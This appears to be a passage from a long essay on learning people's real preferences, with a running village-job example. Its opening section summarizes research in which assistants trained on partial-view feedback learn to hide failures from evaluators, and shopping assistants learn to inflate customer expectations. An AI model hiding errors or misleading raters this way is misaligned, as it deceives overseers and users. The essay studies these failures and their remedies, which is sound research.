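People who rate AI systems can also have false beliefs about what they are rating. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study evaluators who see only part of what a system did. In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can use a command that hides error messages. When the evaluator sees no message about a package, the assistant may never have tried to install it, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error. She can't tell which. If she usually assumes it never tried, a hidden failure looks better to her than a visible one, and the assistant learns in training to hide its failures.

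The standard learner assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it learns how good things look to her instead of how good they are. Lang and colleagues describe two faults that can result. In *deceptive inflation*, the system gains approval by increasing how much the evaluator overestimates its work. In *overjustification*, it stops her from underestimating its work but makes the work itself worse, for example by filling the log with details she doesn't want. They compare a system that is best by her feedback but not in reality with one that is really best but that her feedback would not have picked. They prove that if a given course of events always looks the same to the evaluator, the first system must show at least one of these faults relative to the second.

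Now suppose the learner knows what the evaluator believes on seeing each log. It can model her as comparing expected values under those beliefs, which amounts to the first two steps of the information test. This recovers her values only in some cases. If two outcomes look identical to her, her choices depend only on the average of their values, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Say a successful installation looks the same whether error messages were on or off, she thinks the two equally likely, and her choices show that such a log is worth 4 to her. She may value both outcomes at 4, or "on" at 10 and "off" at −2, or the reverse. A system that adopted the last of these would switch error messages off whenever it could, and no amount of further feedback of this kind would rule that out. Lang and colleagues call the remaining uncertainty the *ambiguity*.

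In a small test with simulated evaluators, the standard learner chose the wrong action in all four cases, and a learner that modelled the evaluator's beliefs chose the right one in three. The theory predicted some ambiguity in two of the cases, and the researchers attribute one of the successes to luck.

They also prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small error about the evaluator's beliefs causes only a small error about her values. Similarly, if the learner infers that the villager believed the job paid 9 when she really believed it paid 8, it estimates that c is above 2 instead of above 1. But a small error in c can still reverse the predicted choice if c is close to 6.

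### How much feedback is enough

People don't carry around a probability for every possible course of events, and nobody could write such a list down for them. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a story is scary. Their *human belief model* has four parts:

- the features the person cares about
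- how strongly each feature is present in each possible outcome
- how strongly the person believes each feature is present in what she is shown
- any limits on what she might value

A person's rating of an item is the sum, over its features, of the strength she believes each feature has times the weight she gives it. The item's true value to her is the same sum with the true strengths. A learner can therefore work out the weights from her ratings and apply them to the true strengths, which is a simple form of the information test.

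In their first example, a child called Alice rates four stories.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Subtracting story 2 twice from story 4 leaves one unit of non-linear telling and a rating of 2, so non-linear telling has a weight of 2. Her rating of story 2 then implies a weight of −1 for moral lessons, and her ratings of the other two stories imply weights of 1 for scariness and −2 for rule-breaking. These four ratings are enough to predict how much she will like any other story.

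Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if the ratings determine the value of every possible outcome. This is guaranteed if we can build the true features of every outcome by adding and subtracting the features the person believed she saw, as with the stories.

In another of their examples, the belief model is incomplete. An evaluator rates pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one. She has never noticed a flaw, so her ratings don't show how much she minds them, and a learner could match her ratings perfectly with a reward function that favours flaws. Adding a piece of code in which she does notice a flaw solves the problem, even though she still misses the first. So she can be wrong about some items, provided that the learner correctly models what she believed about each and that her ratings somewhere reflect everything that matters.

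The same method would learn more from a rating by the villager than from her refusal. Suppose she rates working at home at 3.5 and the town job, as she imagines it, at 3. She thinks the job pays 8, which is worth 4 to her, so the travel must lower her rating by 1. At the true pay, the job is worth 5.5 to her. This works only if she can put accurate numbers on her wants. It also misses anything about the job that she has never imagined, such as having company on the road.

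In practice, nobody knows a person's exact belief model. Lang and Forré prove that a learner can use a richer model if it is complete and can reproduce every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model. They propose giving the AI model the person's blind spots by prompting it to think like a typical evaluator or by using a version from earlier in its training. They did not test these ideas, and they note that an AI model may imitate a person's answers without sharing the person's beliefs internally.

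### Ratings given after the outcome

If modelling a person's beliefs is too hard, the learner can instead ask for her rating once she knows more. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) train shopping assistants this way in *RLHS*. Normally a customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends, so an assistant can earn a high rating by making her expect too much of a product. In their method, the rating comes after a model has simulated what she buys and whether it meets her needs. As long as the simulation doesn't draw on the assistant's claims, the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating.

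A language model simulated the customers and supplied about 11,000 comparisons per task for training. The researchers then tested the assistants on 200 people. Half used an assistant trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained on hindsight ratings. Each participant had a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution, and questioned the assistant before deciding whether to buy. Participants then rated the assistant, and buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

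| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

(True utility is −1 for a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.)

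The first ratings are almost the same, although one assistant served people much worse. But the experimenters told participants what to want, so the study shows only that hindsight corrects beliefs about how to satisfy a known want. The study could not have detected a customer who wanted little because she had never been able to afford more. Liang and colleagues add that a simple simulation may miss consequences that unfold over a long time and in several stages.

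Like the participants who bought nothing, the villager receives no further information. After a day at home she finds out that piecework paid 7, as she expected, and learns nothing about the job she turned down. To correct her belief, a simulation would have to show her the outcome of the option she refused. But if she gave her rating only after a year in town, it might reflect Elster's readaptation as well as knowledge.

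### Simulated informed opinion

Political scientists have tried to run an information test on whole electorates. Larry Bartels (1996), in *Uninformed Votes*, and Scott Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, used surveys that recorded people's opinions, political knowledge and background. They fitted a statistical model in which the effect of each background characteristic, such as age or income, could depend on how much a person knew. They then used the model to predict what people would say if their backgrounds stayed the same but they knew as much as the best informed.

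Suppose a survey of the village produced these figures:

| Age | Share of the village | Share who know about the job | Prefer town, among those who know | Prefer town, among those who don't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 40 | 50% | 20% | 70% | 30% |
| 40 and over | 50% | 10% | 40% | 20% |

Now, 30 per cent of the villagers prefer town. If everyone answered like the informed people their own age, 55 per cent would.

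Bartels applied the method to six American presidential elections. He estimated that a voter's probability of supporting a candidate differed, on average, by about ten percentage points from what it would have been with full information. Many of these differences cancelled out, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. Althaus applied the method to policy questions.

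A researcher using this method doesn't have to decide which of a person's beliefs are false, or even find out what they are. But the villagers under 40 who know about the job may know because they already wanted to work in town and asked about it. If that accounts for the whole difference, informing everyone else would leave the share who prefer town at 30 per cent, yet the survey results would be the same either way. Adjusting for background helps only with characteristics that the survey recorded. The people who know most about the job may also be those the employer is willing to hire, so a researcher can mistake the effect of having the option for the effect of knowing about it. Trials that give information to people at random avoid these problems.

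### Whose facts, and how many

The third step of the information test requires someone to supply the accurate beliefs. Even the pay can be hard to get right. Suppose the employer deducts 4 of the 13 for meals. The job then pays 9, and the informed villager would choose town only if c is below 2. A learner that used the figure of 13 would call her refusal a mistake for every c between 2 and 6. Her own figure of 8 was closer to the truth, perhaps because a cousin had told her about the deductions. The learner should find out why she holds a belief before correcting it.

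Other beliefs are harder to classify. If she thinks that women who work in town lose their neighbours' respect, this may be true only because the neighbours believe it too. If she thinks town life is corrupting, her belief is part prediction and part moral judgement, and a learner that marks it false may be replacing her values with its own. Whoever supplies the facts may also have an interest in the answer, as an employer short of workers would. A cautious learner could correct only beliefs that she agrees a payslip or a timetable would settle, and show separately how its forecast depends on the others.

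Someone also has to decide when she knows enough, and correcting one more belief doesn't always bring the forecast closer to her fully informed choice. Suppose c is 4, and she learns these facts one at a time:

| What she has just learned | Value of home | Value of town after travel | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet (she thinks the job pays 8) | 7 | 4 | Home |
| The job pays 13 | 7 | 9 | Town |
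| It closes for part of the year, so it averages 10 | 7 | 6 | Home |
| The buyer of her piecework is about to cut her pay to 5 | 5 | 6 | Town |

A tester who stopped after the third line would report an informed preference for home. One reasonable rule is to stop when every remaining fact is so unlikely to change her choice that it isn't worth looking up, though the learner can apply this rule only to facts it has thought of.

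How she learns the facts may matter too. A film of the town on payday might persuade her to go when the figure of 13 alone didn't. It could do so by convincing her that the wages are real or by making her want the crowds and the shops. The tester can't tell which from her choice alone, because raising the pay she expects by 3 has the same effect as lowering c by 3. The tester can ask what she now thinks the job pays. If she still thinks it pays 8 but wants to go, the film has changed something other than her belief about pay, though it may have taught her some other fact about the town. Giving another group the same facts in writing would help show whether the facts themselves or their presentation on film made the difference.

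### Full-information accounts of value

Some philosophers use a version of the information test to define what is good for a person. Richard Brandt (1979), in *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, calls a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, asks what a fully informed version of the person would want her actual self to want. Forecasting an informed choice doesn't require either view, but objections to these views matter once a learner uses the forecast as a guide to what is good for the person.

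One objection is that an informed person has different needs from an uninformed one. The actual villager has good reason to ask what the job pays, but her informed self already knows and so has no wish to ask. Railton's version deals with this through the example of Lonnie, a traveller who doesn't realise he is dehydrated and craves milk, which would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids. Similarly, the informed villager would want her actual self to ask about the pay. A learner meant to advise her should therefore predict what her informed self would want for her as she is now.

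David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, and Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubt that one person could have all the relevant information. We can know what some lives are like only by living them, and living one changes how the others seem. After a year in town, the villager can no longer experience the village as someone who never left it. If she tried the two lives in the opposite order, she might rank them differently. A defender can reply that most choices don't require knowledge of whole lives, and that if the order affects her ranking, there may be no fact about which life is better for her. This reply works well when she is mistaken about pay, but less well when she is deciding whether to leave the village for good, since that is a choice between whole lives.

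Vivid information raises a problem for these accounts as well as for the test. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings*, Allan Gibbard (1990) points out that vividly picturing other people's innards might put someone off eating in company, but that this is no reason to dine alone. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, David Velleman (1988) argues that people can represent the same facts in many ways, which may produce different desires. A defender could count only the desires that every representation produces, but would then have no verdict on the rest.

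The most serious difficulty with adapted preferences is that a fully informed person may still have them. Suppose c is 10 because the villager spent years shut out of the job, and would have been 2 if the job had always been open. Once she knows the pay, she values town at 13 − 10 = 3 and home at 7, so she stays at home and passes the information test. If c had been 2, she would have valued town at 11. Brandt expected that exposure to the facts would weaken desires that early deprivation had exaggerated. He may be right about some people, but the villager could understand why she dreads the road and still dread it. The four-step procedure can't predict which will happen, because its third step keeps her utilities fixed.

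## Asking people, or models of people, what they would choose

A learner that can't calculate whether the villager would still dread the road can ask her. Asking takes little effort, needs no choice model, and draws on things she knows about herself that aren't in any record. But the question is about a job she doesn't have, so her answer depends on how the question describes the job and on what she assumes about the rest.

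### Wording the question

A usable question might be: "Suppose the town employer offers you a job tomorrow. It pays 13 a day after deductions, you would walk there and back, and you could return to your piecework at any time. Would you take it?" This describes a certain offer of one job and gives its terms, including the option to return to piecework. The offer comes tomorrow, when her tastes will be what they are now. Beginning with "Suppose the employer had always hired from your village" would make it the always-open question, and asking what she would want after a year in the job would make it the lived-with question.

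Other changes are easier to miss:

| Change to the wording | What she is now answering |
| --- | --- |
| Leave out the pay | Whether she would take the job at the pay she imagines |
| Leave out the return to piecework | Whether she would risk her present income on work she has never tried |
| "Would you like to be able to work in town?" | Whether she wants the option, which she might value and never use |
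| "Would women here take the job?" | What she thinks of her neighbours (though this may be easier to answer frankly) |

Leaving out the pay can reverse the result. With the earlier numbers, a villager who really favours town stays at home with probability 0.62 if she thinks the job pays 8, but only 0.12 if she knows it pays 13. If villagers like her answer as they would choose, more than half will turn down a job that almost nine in ten would take if they knew what it paid.

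When a job's pay is not stated, people guess it badly. Andresen, Bhuller and Løvgren (2026), in *Pay Beliefs and the Amenity-Pay Tradeoff*, had about 1,000 students in Oslo choose between real job advertisements. The students guessed starting salaries 18 per cent too low on average. They also expected a permanent job to pay 8.5 per cent more than a similar temporary one, when the true difference was 2.2 per cent. When the advertisements left out pay, the students' choices implied that they would give up much less pay for good conditions than when pay was stated, presumably because they assumed that jobs with good conditions also paid well. Seeing the pay in one set of advertisements raised their guesses about other jobs by only 4 per cent. The question put to the villager should therefore state what this job pays, since general information about wages in town may not be enough.

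The format of a question matters as well as its content. Feld, Nagy and Osman (2020), in *Comparing Methods to Estimate Valuations of Job Attributes*, randomly assigned Egyptian job seekers to different ways of asking how much they valued features of a job. The estimates varied substantially between methods, and some widely used methods gave values with the opposite sign to what economic theory predicts. A learner that asks the villager in only one format could not detect such differences.

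### Imagining the job with present tastes

She will answer even a well-worded question based on the tastes and beliefs she has now. She has never walked the road every day, so she has to imagine it. If she doesn't foresee that she would come to mind it less, she will misjudge life in the job. Her response to a real offer has the same problem until she has tried the work.

A second problem is specific to adaptation. Suppose her wish for the job faded because there was no point in wanting it. Asking her to imagine that the job is open doesn't change this, because the employer still doesn't hire from her village and she will go back to piecework when the conversation ends. A real offer would remove the cause of the adaptation, so she could sincerely say that she wouldn't want the job even if it were open, and yet take it if the employer offered it.

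"I would stay" is weaker evidence than "I would go" when many villagers who would take a real offer still say they would stay. Suppose 90 per cent of villagers who really favour home say they would stay, and so do 70 per cent of those who would take a real offer. If the learner starts with even odds, "I would stay" raises the probability that a villager really favours home only to 0.56, while "I would go" lowers it to 0.25. The 70 per cent is an assumption. Measuring it would require asking people the question and later making them the offer.

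### How far answers differ from real choices

Economists call the gap between answers and behaviour *hypothetical bias*. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, define it as the deviation that comes from collecting choices in a hypothetical setting instead of a more realistic one. Most of the measurements concern *willingness to pay*, the highest price at which someone would buy a thing, and reviews of them disagree about the size of the gap:

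- Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21 per cent on average.
- *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* covers 87 valuation studies and puts the overstatement at a factor of about two.
- Kanya (2019) reviewed 50 papers. Stated amounts averaged 3.2 times actual ones, though a pooled estimate that weights the studies statistically came to 1.79. Individual ratios ran from 0.7 to 11.8, so in some comparisons people understated what they would pay.

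Schmidt and Bijmolt also found a larger bias for expensive products and for specialty goods, which buyers find harder to assess. The villager's answer may therefore be further off than an answer about groceries, because a daily job in a town she hardly knows is both a large commitment and hard to assess. Contrary to the advice of marketing textbooks, inferring a price from people's choices among invented products added about 10 percentage points to the bias compared with asking them directly. If the same holds for jobs, the learner could ask the villager for the lowest pay at which she would go. If she says 17 and earns 7 at home, then travel costs her the equivalent of 10 units of pay.

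Much of this evidence compares hypothetical choices with slightly less hypothetical ones. In the choice experiments that Haghani and colleagues reviewed, 39 comparisons used choices with at least some real consequences as the benchmark, often in a laboratory. Only seven used natural behaviour, where people didn't know anyone was observing them.

Moving away is closer to the villager's decision than shopping is. *Emigration Intentions* followed people in the Netherlands who said in 2004 or 2005 that they intended to emigrate. Within two years, 24 per cent had gone. The study counts this as good prediction because emigration is rare, but about three in four had not yet done what they said they would. For the option-set test, we would also need the share of people who said they would stay and then left once they could.

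Hypothetical bias usually makes people too ready to accept an imagined option, while adaptation makes them too ready to refuse it. The two errors might offset each other in the villager's answer, but they may not be the same size. The standard remedies for hypothetical bias can also make her answer less accurate. Haghani and colleagues report that it generally helps to warn people beforehand that respondents tend to overstate, remind them of their budget, or have them swear to answer honestly. But a warning about overstatement would push the villager towards "no", where adaptation has already pushed her. They also list giving people time to think and asking how certain they are, which don't so obviously favour either answer.

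### Hypotheticals that nobody asks

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has proposed defining a person's preferences by how she would react to questions that the learner never asks her. He starts by observing that people think with small mental models, such as a picture of which friends are involved with whom, and judge some situations in a model to be better than others. Only a few of these judgements are active at any moment, and something has to bring the rest to mind.

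In Armstrong's proposal, a *one-step hypothetical* is a short imagined event that would do this, such as a friend's question, an email or something on television. The person only has to think about it, not answer. Her preferences are the judgements that all such events would produce within a short period, perhaps a week, if each were the first to happen in that period. Nobody could intervene on one person so many times, so the learner estimates her reactions.

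Only short, first interventions are allowed, to keep the learner from changing her. By asking a long series of questions, it could talk her into almost anything. The permitted interventions can still raise matters she has never considered, such as Armstrong's example of whether Neanderthals should have human rights if someone found a surviving tribe. The method therefore suits a villager who has never thought about working in town and so has no ranking for the ordinary tests to examine.

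Armstrong expects the reactions to contradict each other, because the model a question calls up depends on its phrasing and can also change with the day or with who asks. He also accepts that some hypotheticals would partly create judgements rather than only reveal existing ones. His original proposal leaves the contradictions to be dealt with separately. In a later research agenda, he suggests weighting the judgements by their strength, combining them into one utility function, and letting the person's *meta-preferences* (her preferences about her own preferences) adjust the result.

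Suppose the learner estimates these reactions for the villager:

| Imagined event | Her judgement | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her sister asks whether she would like to earn 13 a day | Town is better | 3 |
| A neighbour mentions that the road floods | Home is better | 4 |
| A friend offers to walk with her | Town is better | 2 |

Together, these favour town by 1. If she would rather not let fear of the road rule her life, the learner might halve the weight on the second judgement, and town would lead by 3. But if it kept the full weight and counted a second, similar event about the weather, home would lead by 3. So the answer depends on which events count and how the learner groups similar ones, and her reactions can't determine either one.

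A week of imagined events reveals her present tastes, perhaps including some she has never had reason to voice, but it is too short to show how she would feel after a year on the road. Estimating her reactions also requires a good model of her, which a learner would have to build from what she and others have said and chosen.

### Stated priorities and what people reward

Developers of AI systems already collect both kinds of evidence. In the public PRISM dataset, people first rated how important various qualities of an AI's answers were to them. They then held conversations in which up to four models answered the same opening message, and rated each answer. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,396 of these people and their ratings of 29,347 answers.

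Whether the stated priorities matched the ratings depended on how the researchers measured the qualities. They first used features of the text, such as the density of numbers and names as a stand-in for "factual and informative". People who put more priority on a quality did not, on average, give its text feature more weight in their ratings. When the researchers then used other participants' impressions of each model, the priorities did match the ratings. In an analysis that included both kinds of measure and a third, intermediate one, a one-standard-deviation rise in priority went with a rise of 0.85 rating points in the weight on the quality as others perceived it, and 0.00 in the weight on its text feature. A learner that had checked only the text features might have concluded that people don't know what they want.

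Concrete requests were more informative about concrete features. Answer length was more strongly associated with ratings than any other feature, although the survey never asked about it. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight. By analogy, a learner may find out more about the villager's choices from her complaint that the walk is too long than from her statement that she values "a good life".

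None of this personal information helped much in predicting individual choices. A model fitted to all participants together ranked 65.8 per cent of answer pairs correctly. Adding personal information raised that by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model raised it by 1.11. The median participant had only six conversations, which the simulations suggest was too few to estimate a person's own weights reliably.

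Another way to use what people say is to show them what the learner has inferred. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had people make 20 choices, each between two actions in a moral dilemma or between two films. After each choice, one group saw three of the model's inferences in plain words, for example that they liked emotional depth, and could confirm or remove each. The researchers then tested how well the model predicted held-out choices.

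For moral dilemmas, this feedback raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points over the same model without it. For films, it made no reliable difference (−0.7 points), but people still preferred the summary of their tastes that used their feedback. A separate group re-rated the inferences on a five-level scale, which improved accuracy by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films.

The film result is a reason for caution in the villager's case, because people endorsed a description of themselves that predicted their choices no better. If a learner showed her the inference "you would rather work at home", she would probably confirm it whether or not her preference had adapted. It might be more useful to ask her to correct the inferred reason. If the learner wrote "you stay at home because you dislike the work in town" and she crossed that out and mentioned the employer, the learner would discover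 something important about her options.

### Digital twins and individual answers

Asking people takes their time, so researchers have tried asking language models instead. In this research, a *digital twin* is a language model that uses a real person's earlier answers to answer new questions as that person would. Early results looked good. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that twins based on interviews scored 0.83 on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, while models given only demographic facts scored 0.74. A score of 1 here would mean that the twin matched a person's answers as well as the person did when asked again. The twins scored 0.66 on economic games.

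A larger test was less encouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each digital twin one real American's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on both the people and their twins. They scored accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's on the relevant scale.

| What answered | Accuracy for individuals | Correlation with the person |
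| --- | --- | --- |
| Twin with all the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Model with demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only a modest improvement on the 0.629 that random answers get. The hundreds of extra answers made twins slightly better at ranking people against each other, but no more accurate than twins given only age, income and the other demographic facts. Demographic facts may not help much either. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), by the three researchers who analysed PRISM, tested four language models given such facts. None predicted individuals' survey answers better than the best conventional statistical method, and on questions about values across cultures all of them did much worse.

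The twins in the study by Peng and colleagues missed the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations, about the error one would expect from surveying ten people. But good averages don't imply good individual predictions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly in 12 behavioural experiments. The median correlation was 0.028 for predicting which individuals would answer above or below the average for their experimental group.

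| Experiment | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Correlation for individuals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framing | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| Anchoring | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 |
| Proportion dominance | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 |

In the framing experiment, the twins reproduced the average effect of describing a choice differently but gave almost no information about which people answered unusually. They distinguished between individuals best in the proportion dominance experiment, but there they got the direction of the average effect wrong. Newer models improved the results only somewhat. On questions about how Democrats and Republicans see each other, where knowing a person's party should help a lot, the best correlation was 0.222, from GPT-5.4.

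If an employer wanted to know how many people in a village would take a job, the twins' average answer might be a reasonable first guess, provided someone had checked it on similar decisions. But these correlations are too low for a twin's answer to replace an individual villager's own. A cautious design would refer difficult questions back to her. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested such a design, in which the twin answered only when its confidence was above 75 per cent. It answered 51.1 per cent of the questions, with an average error of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale, and left the rest to the person.

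A simulated person's answers may also fail to predict what the same simulation does. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave language models 24 sets of priorities. They measured the models' preferences with standard questionnaires and choice tasks, and had them play three games about shared resources. The measured preferences did not consistently predict how the models played. A simulated villager might therefore turn down the job when asked about it but take it in a simulation of village life.

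### Options that nobody in the data had

All these scores measure how well a twin reproduces what a person says or does now. A perfect twin of the fox would say that the grapes are sour. A perfect twin of the villager would say that home is better and would score full marks, but its answer wouldn't show whether the villager's preference had adapted.

To do better, the twin would need data on how people like her react when a job that was closed to them opens. Suppose all of a model's training text about such villages comes from places where the employer never hired, and 90 per cent of the women there say they prefer home. The model will learn that women like her prefer home, and more text from the same places would make it more confident of this, even if 60 per cent of the women would take a real offer. A rule that refers only uncertain questions back to the person would then fail to refer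 this one, because the model would be confident in its answer.

Language models are also trained on text about people whose options did widen, including migrants' memoirs, studies of employment schemes, and arguments about adapted preferences. This could help a model suggest that the villager's contentment may have other explanations. But people who left and did well may be more likely to write about it than people who tried living in town and came home, so such text could just as easily make the model overestimate how many would go. The model would have to infer how each writer came to have a choice, and the text often leaves that out.

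The known errors of twins also matter most for people with few options. Peng and colleagues found that twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes. The twins also correctly answered factual questions that their human counterparts got wrong. A twin of the villager might therefore answer as if she knew the usual wage in town, even when the learner is meant to predict what she would do with her present beliefs. Even in the information test, where her beliefs are meant to be corrected, a learner couldn't tell whether the twin had corrected her belief about pay or replaced her tastes with more typical ones.

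Real choices can correct a model's average error. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a few hundred human answers removed most of the error for most models. But the researchers couldn't check a correction carried over to a second group of people, because that group had never answered the questions. A learner would have the same problem if it corrected its simulated villagers with data from a village where the employer had always hired. To check the result, it would need data on what some people in her own village did after the job opened.

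## Opening real options and watching what people do

The town employer could supply that data by hiring some of the villagers. If a lottery decides who gets an offer, the people with offers and the people without will on average have the same tastes, habits and beliefs. Any later difference between the groups must come from the offers, or from chance if the groups are small. A second lottery can decide who hears the true pay. A trial like this needs no choice model and doesn't depend on people predicting what they would do.

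The result is only an average, though. If half the people with offers go to town, a learner can infer that about half of people like the villager would go, but not whether she would.

### Two lotteries and four groups

Suppose half the village favours home and half favours town, with the same utilities as before, and everyone thinks the job pays 8 instead of 13. The two lotteries divide the villagers into four groups. The table shows the share of each group who would go to town on the first day and the share who would say they prefer town. In the third column, the false belief about pay is the only problem. In the last column, the people who favour town have also stopped wanting a job they can't have, and will want it again as soon as the employer offers it.

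| Group | Go to town | Say they prefer town (false belief only) | Say they prefer town (false belief and adaptation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No offer, not told the pay | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No offer, told the pay | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Offer, not told the pay | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Offer, told the pay | 50% | 50% | 50% |

(The 19 per cent go because choices are noisy, and they would find out the pay when they got there.)

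People make the same choices in both cases. Adaptation changes only what people in the second group say, who know the pay but can't have the job. A trial that gave people the offer and the facts together would have no such group, and a trial that recorded only who turned up for work would miss the difference even if it included that group.

People also have to be able to take the offer, so it may need to cover the bus fare and have the family's agreement. The researchers should compare everyone who got an offer with everyone who didn't, because the people who took the job probably wanted different things from the start than the people who refused it.

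The length of the job matters too. Hsu, Hussam and colleagues (2026), in *Household Preferences for Women's Employment*, asked married couples in the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh which of them should take a job. The longer the job would last, the more they preferred that the husband take it. So if a villager accepts a week's work in town, we still don't know whether she would accept a year's work.

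### Following the villager through a trial

Suppose the villager says at the start of the trial that home is better. Her answer has three simple explanations. She may have adapted to the job being closed, she may not know what it pays, or years at home may have left her with a dread of the road that doesn't depend on whether the job is open. The table shows which place she would prefer at each stage of the trial under each explanation.

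| Stage | Adaptation | Missing knowledge | Habit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She hears the pay, but the job is still closed | Home | Town | Home |
| The job opens | Town, once she believes the offer | Town | Home |
| She has worked there for a year | Town | Town | Town gains as the road becomes familiar |
| The job closes, and someone asks her the next day | Probably still town | Town | Much as the day before |
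| The job has been closed for six months | Home again | Town | Home gains as the new habit fades |
| The job reopens | Town | Town | Still leaning towards home |

Her response to hearing the pay distinguishes missing knowledge from the other two explanations. So does her response after six months of closure, because she won't forget what she has learned. Elster's reversibility criterion relies on this. Her response when the job opens or reopens distinguishes adaptation from habit, since only habit would keep her at home then. No single stage separates all three explanations, and each may be partly true.

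If habit leads her to refuse the job, she will never spend a year in it. The employer could address this by offering a bonus for the first month, again by lottery, and checking whether the people who came for the bonus stay after it ends.

### Jobs at home and jobs in an office

No trial discussed here includes every stage, but several have offered jobs to people who weren't working. In *Bringing Work Home*, Ho, Jalota and Karandikar (2025) recruited women outside the labour force from 1,670 households in West Bengal. Of these women, 69 per cent had never worked for pay. The researchers didn't mention a job during recruitment, so they weren't selecting women who already wanted one. They then used a lottery to decide whether each woman received no offer or an offer of one of five versions of a month-long job, which mostly involved reading sentences aloud into a phone to help train speech recognition.

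| Version of the job | Share who took it |
| --- | --- |
| In a nearby women-only office, without children | 15% |
| At home, fixed hours, no children beside her | 29% |
| At home, any hours, no children beside her | 29% |
| At home, fixed hours, children allowed | 46% |
| At home, any hours, children allowed | 48% |

Before the trial, these women, like the villager, had a record of day after day without paid work. A value learner that took this record as a preference would have been wrong about nearly half of them if the job was one they could do at home with their children. This is strong evidence that the feasible set matters, but not that preferences had adapted, because many of the women may have wanted paid work all along, as Baber would expect.

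The researchers had also asked the women beforehand which versions they would accept. *Learning from Job Offers About Labor Supply Constraints*, by Ho, Jalota and Karandikar, reports that 42 per cent of the 1,250 women in the offer groups said yes to a job and then didn't start it. Only 36 per cent of the women in the study had the final say over whether they worked, and the researchers suspect that many learned from the offer what their husbands and in-laws would allow. For these women, an employer's offer wasn't enough to make the job feasible.

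Another 15 per cent said they weren't interested in the version the lottery had assigned them. These women are the most relevant to the option-set test, but the researchers made offers only to women who had said they would accept. So the trial can't show how many of them would have taken the same job if offered it. A trial designed to detect adaptation should make the offer regardless of what people say beforehand.

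Two to three months after the first job, the researchers offered the women another, again choosing the version by lottery. Women whose first offer had been for a more flexible job were 8 percentage points more likely to start an office job than women who had received no first offer. The first round of offers also made the women's views on gender roles slightly less traditional, by 0.05 standard deviations on average and 0.11 among those who had started with more traditional views. The early experience clearly had an effect, but it could have changed what the women knew, what they were used to or what their families would accept.

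In an earlier trial in Mumbai, which Ho ran with Suhani Jalota, 3,200 married women received offers of work either at home or in an office, at one of three wages. Fifty-six per cent started the home job and 27 per cent the office job, although the office was five minutes' walk away, admitted only women and allowed children. Jalota, writing for the World Bank, says that higher pay didn't raise take-up, while Ho and colleagues say that it did, but that raising pay nearly fivefold had a quarter of the effect of flexible conditions. Either way, a learner that described the office by its pay and distance would have badly overestimated how many women would go. Something else about leaving home was keeping them away, and the offers alone can't show whether it was the women's own taste or other people's disapproval.

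One way to find out is to vary what other people know as well. *Connecting rural women to global value chains via home-based work* (Adhvaryu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Rajasthan that trained women in crochet and randomly offered them eight weeks of work at home or in a women-only village workshop. The trial also used posters to vary the work's public visibility. G2LM|LIC (2025), the research programme behind the trial, reports that the posters had no detectable effect, though this may only be because they changed little about what the neighbours knew.

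### Trials that changed only what people knew

People can also be wrong about whether others would disapprove of them. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) brought together 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions with others from their neighbourhood. In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three quarters underestimated how many others in their session agreed. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service.

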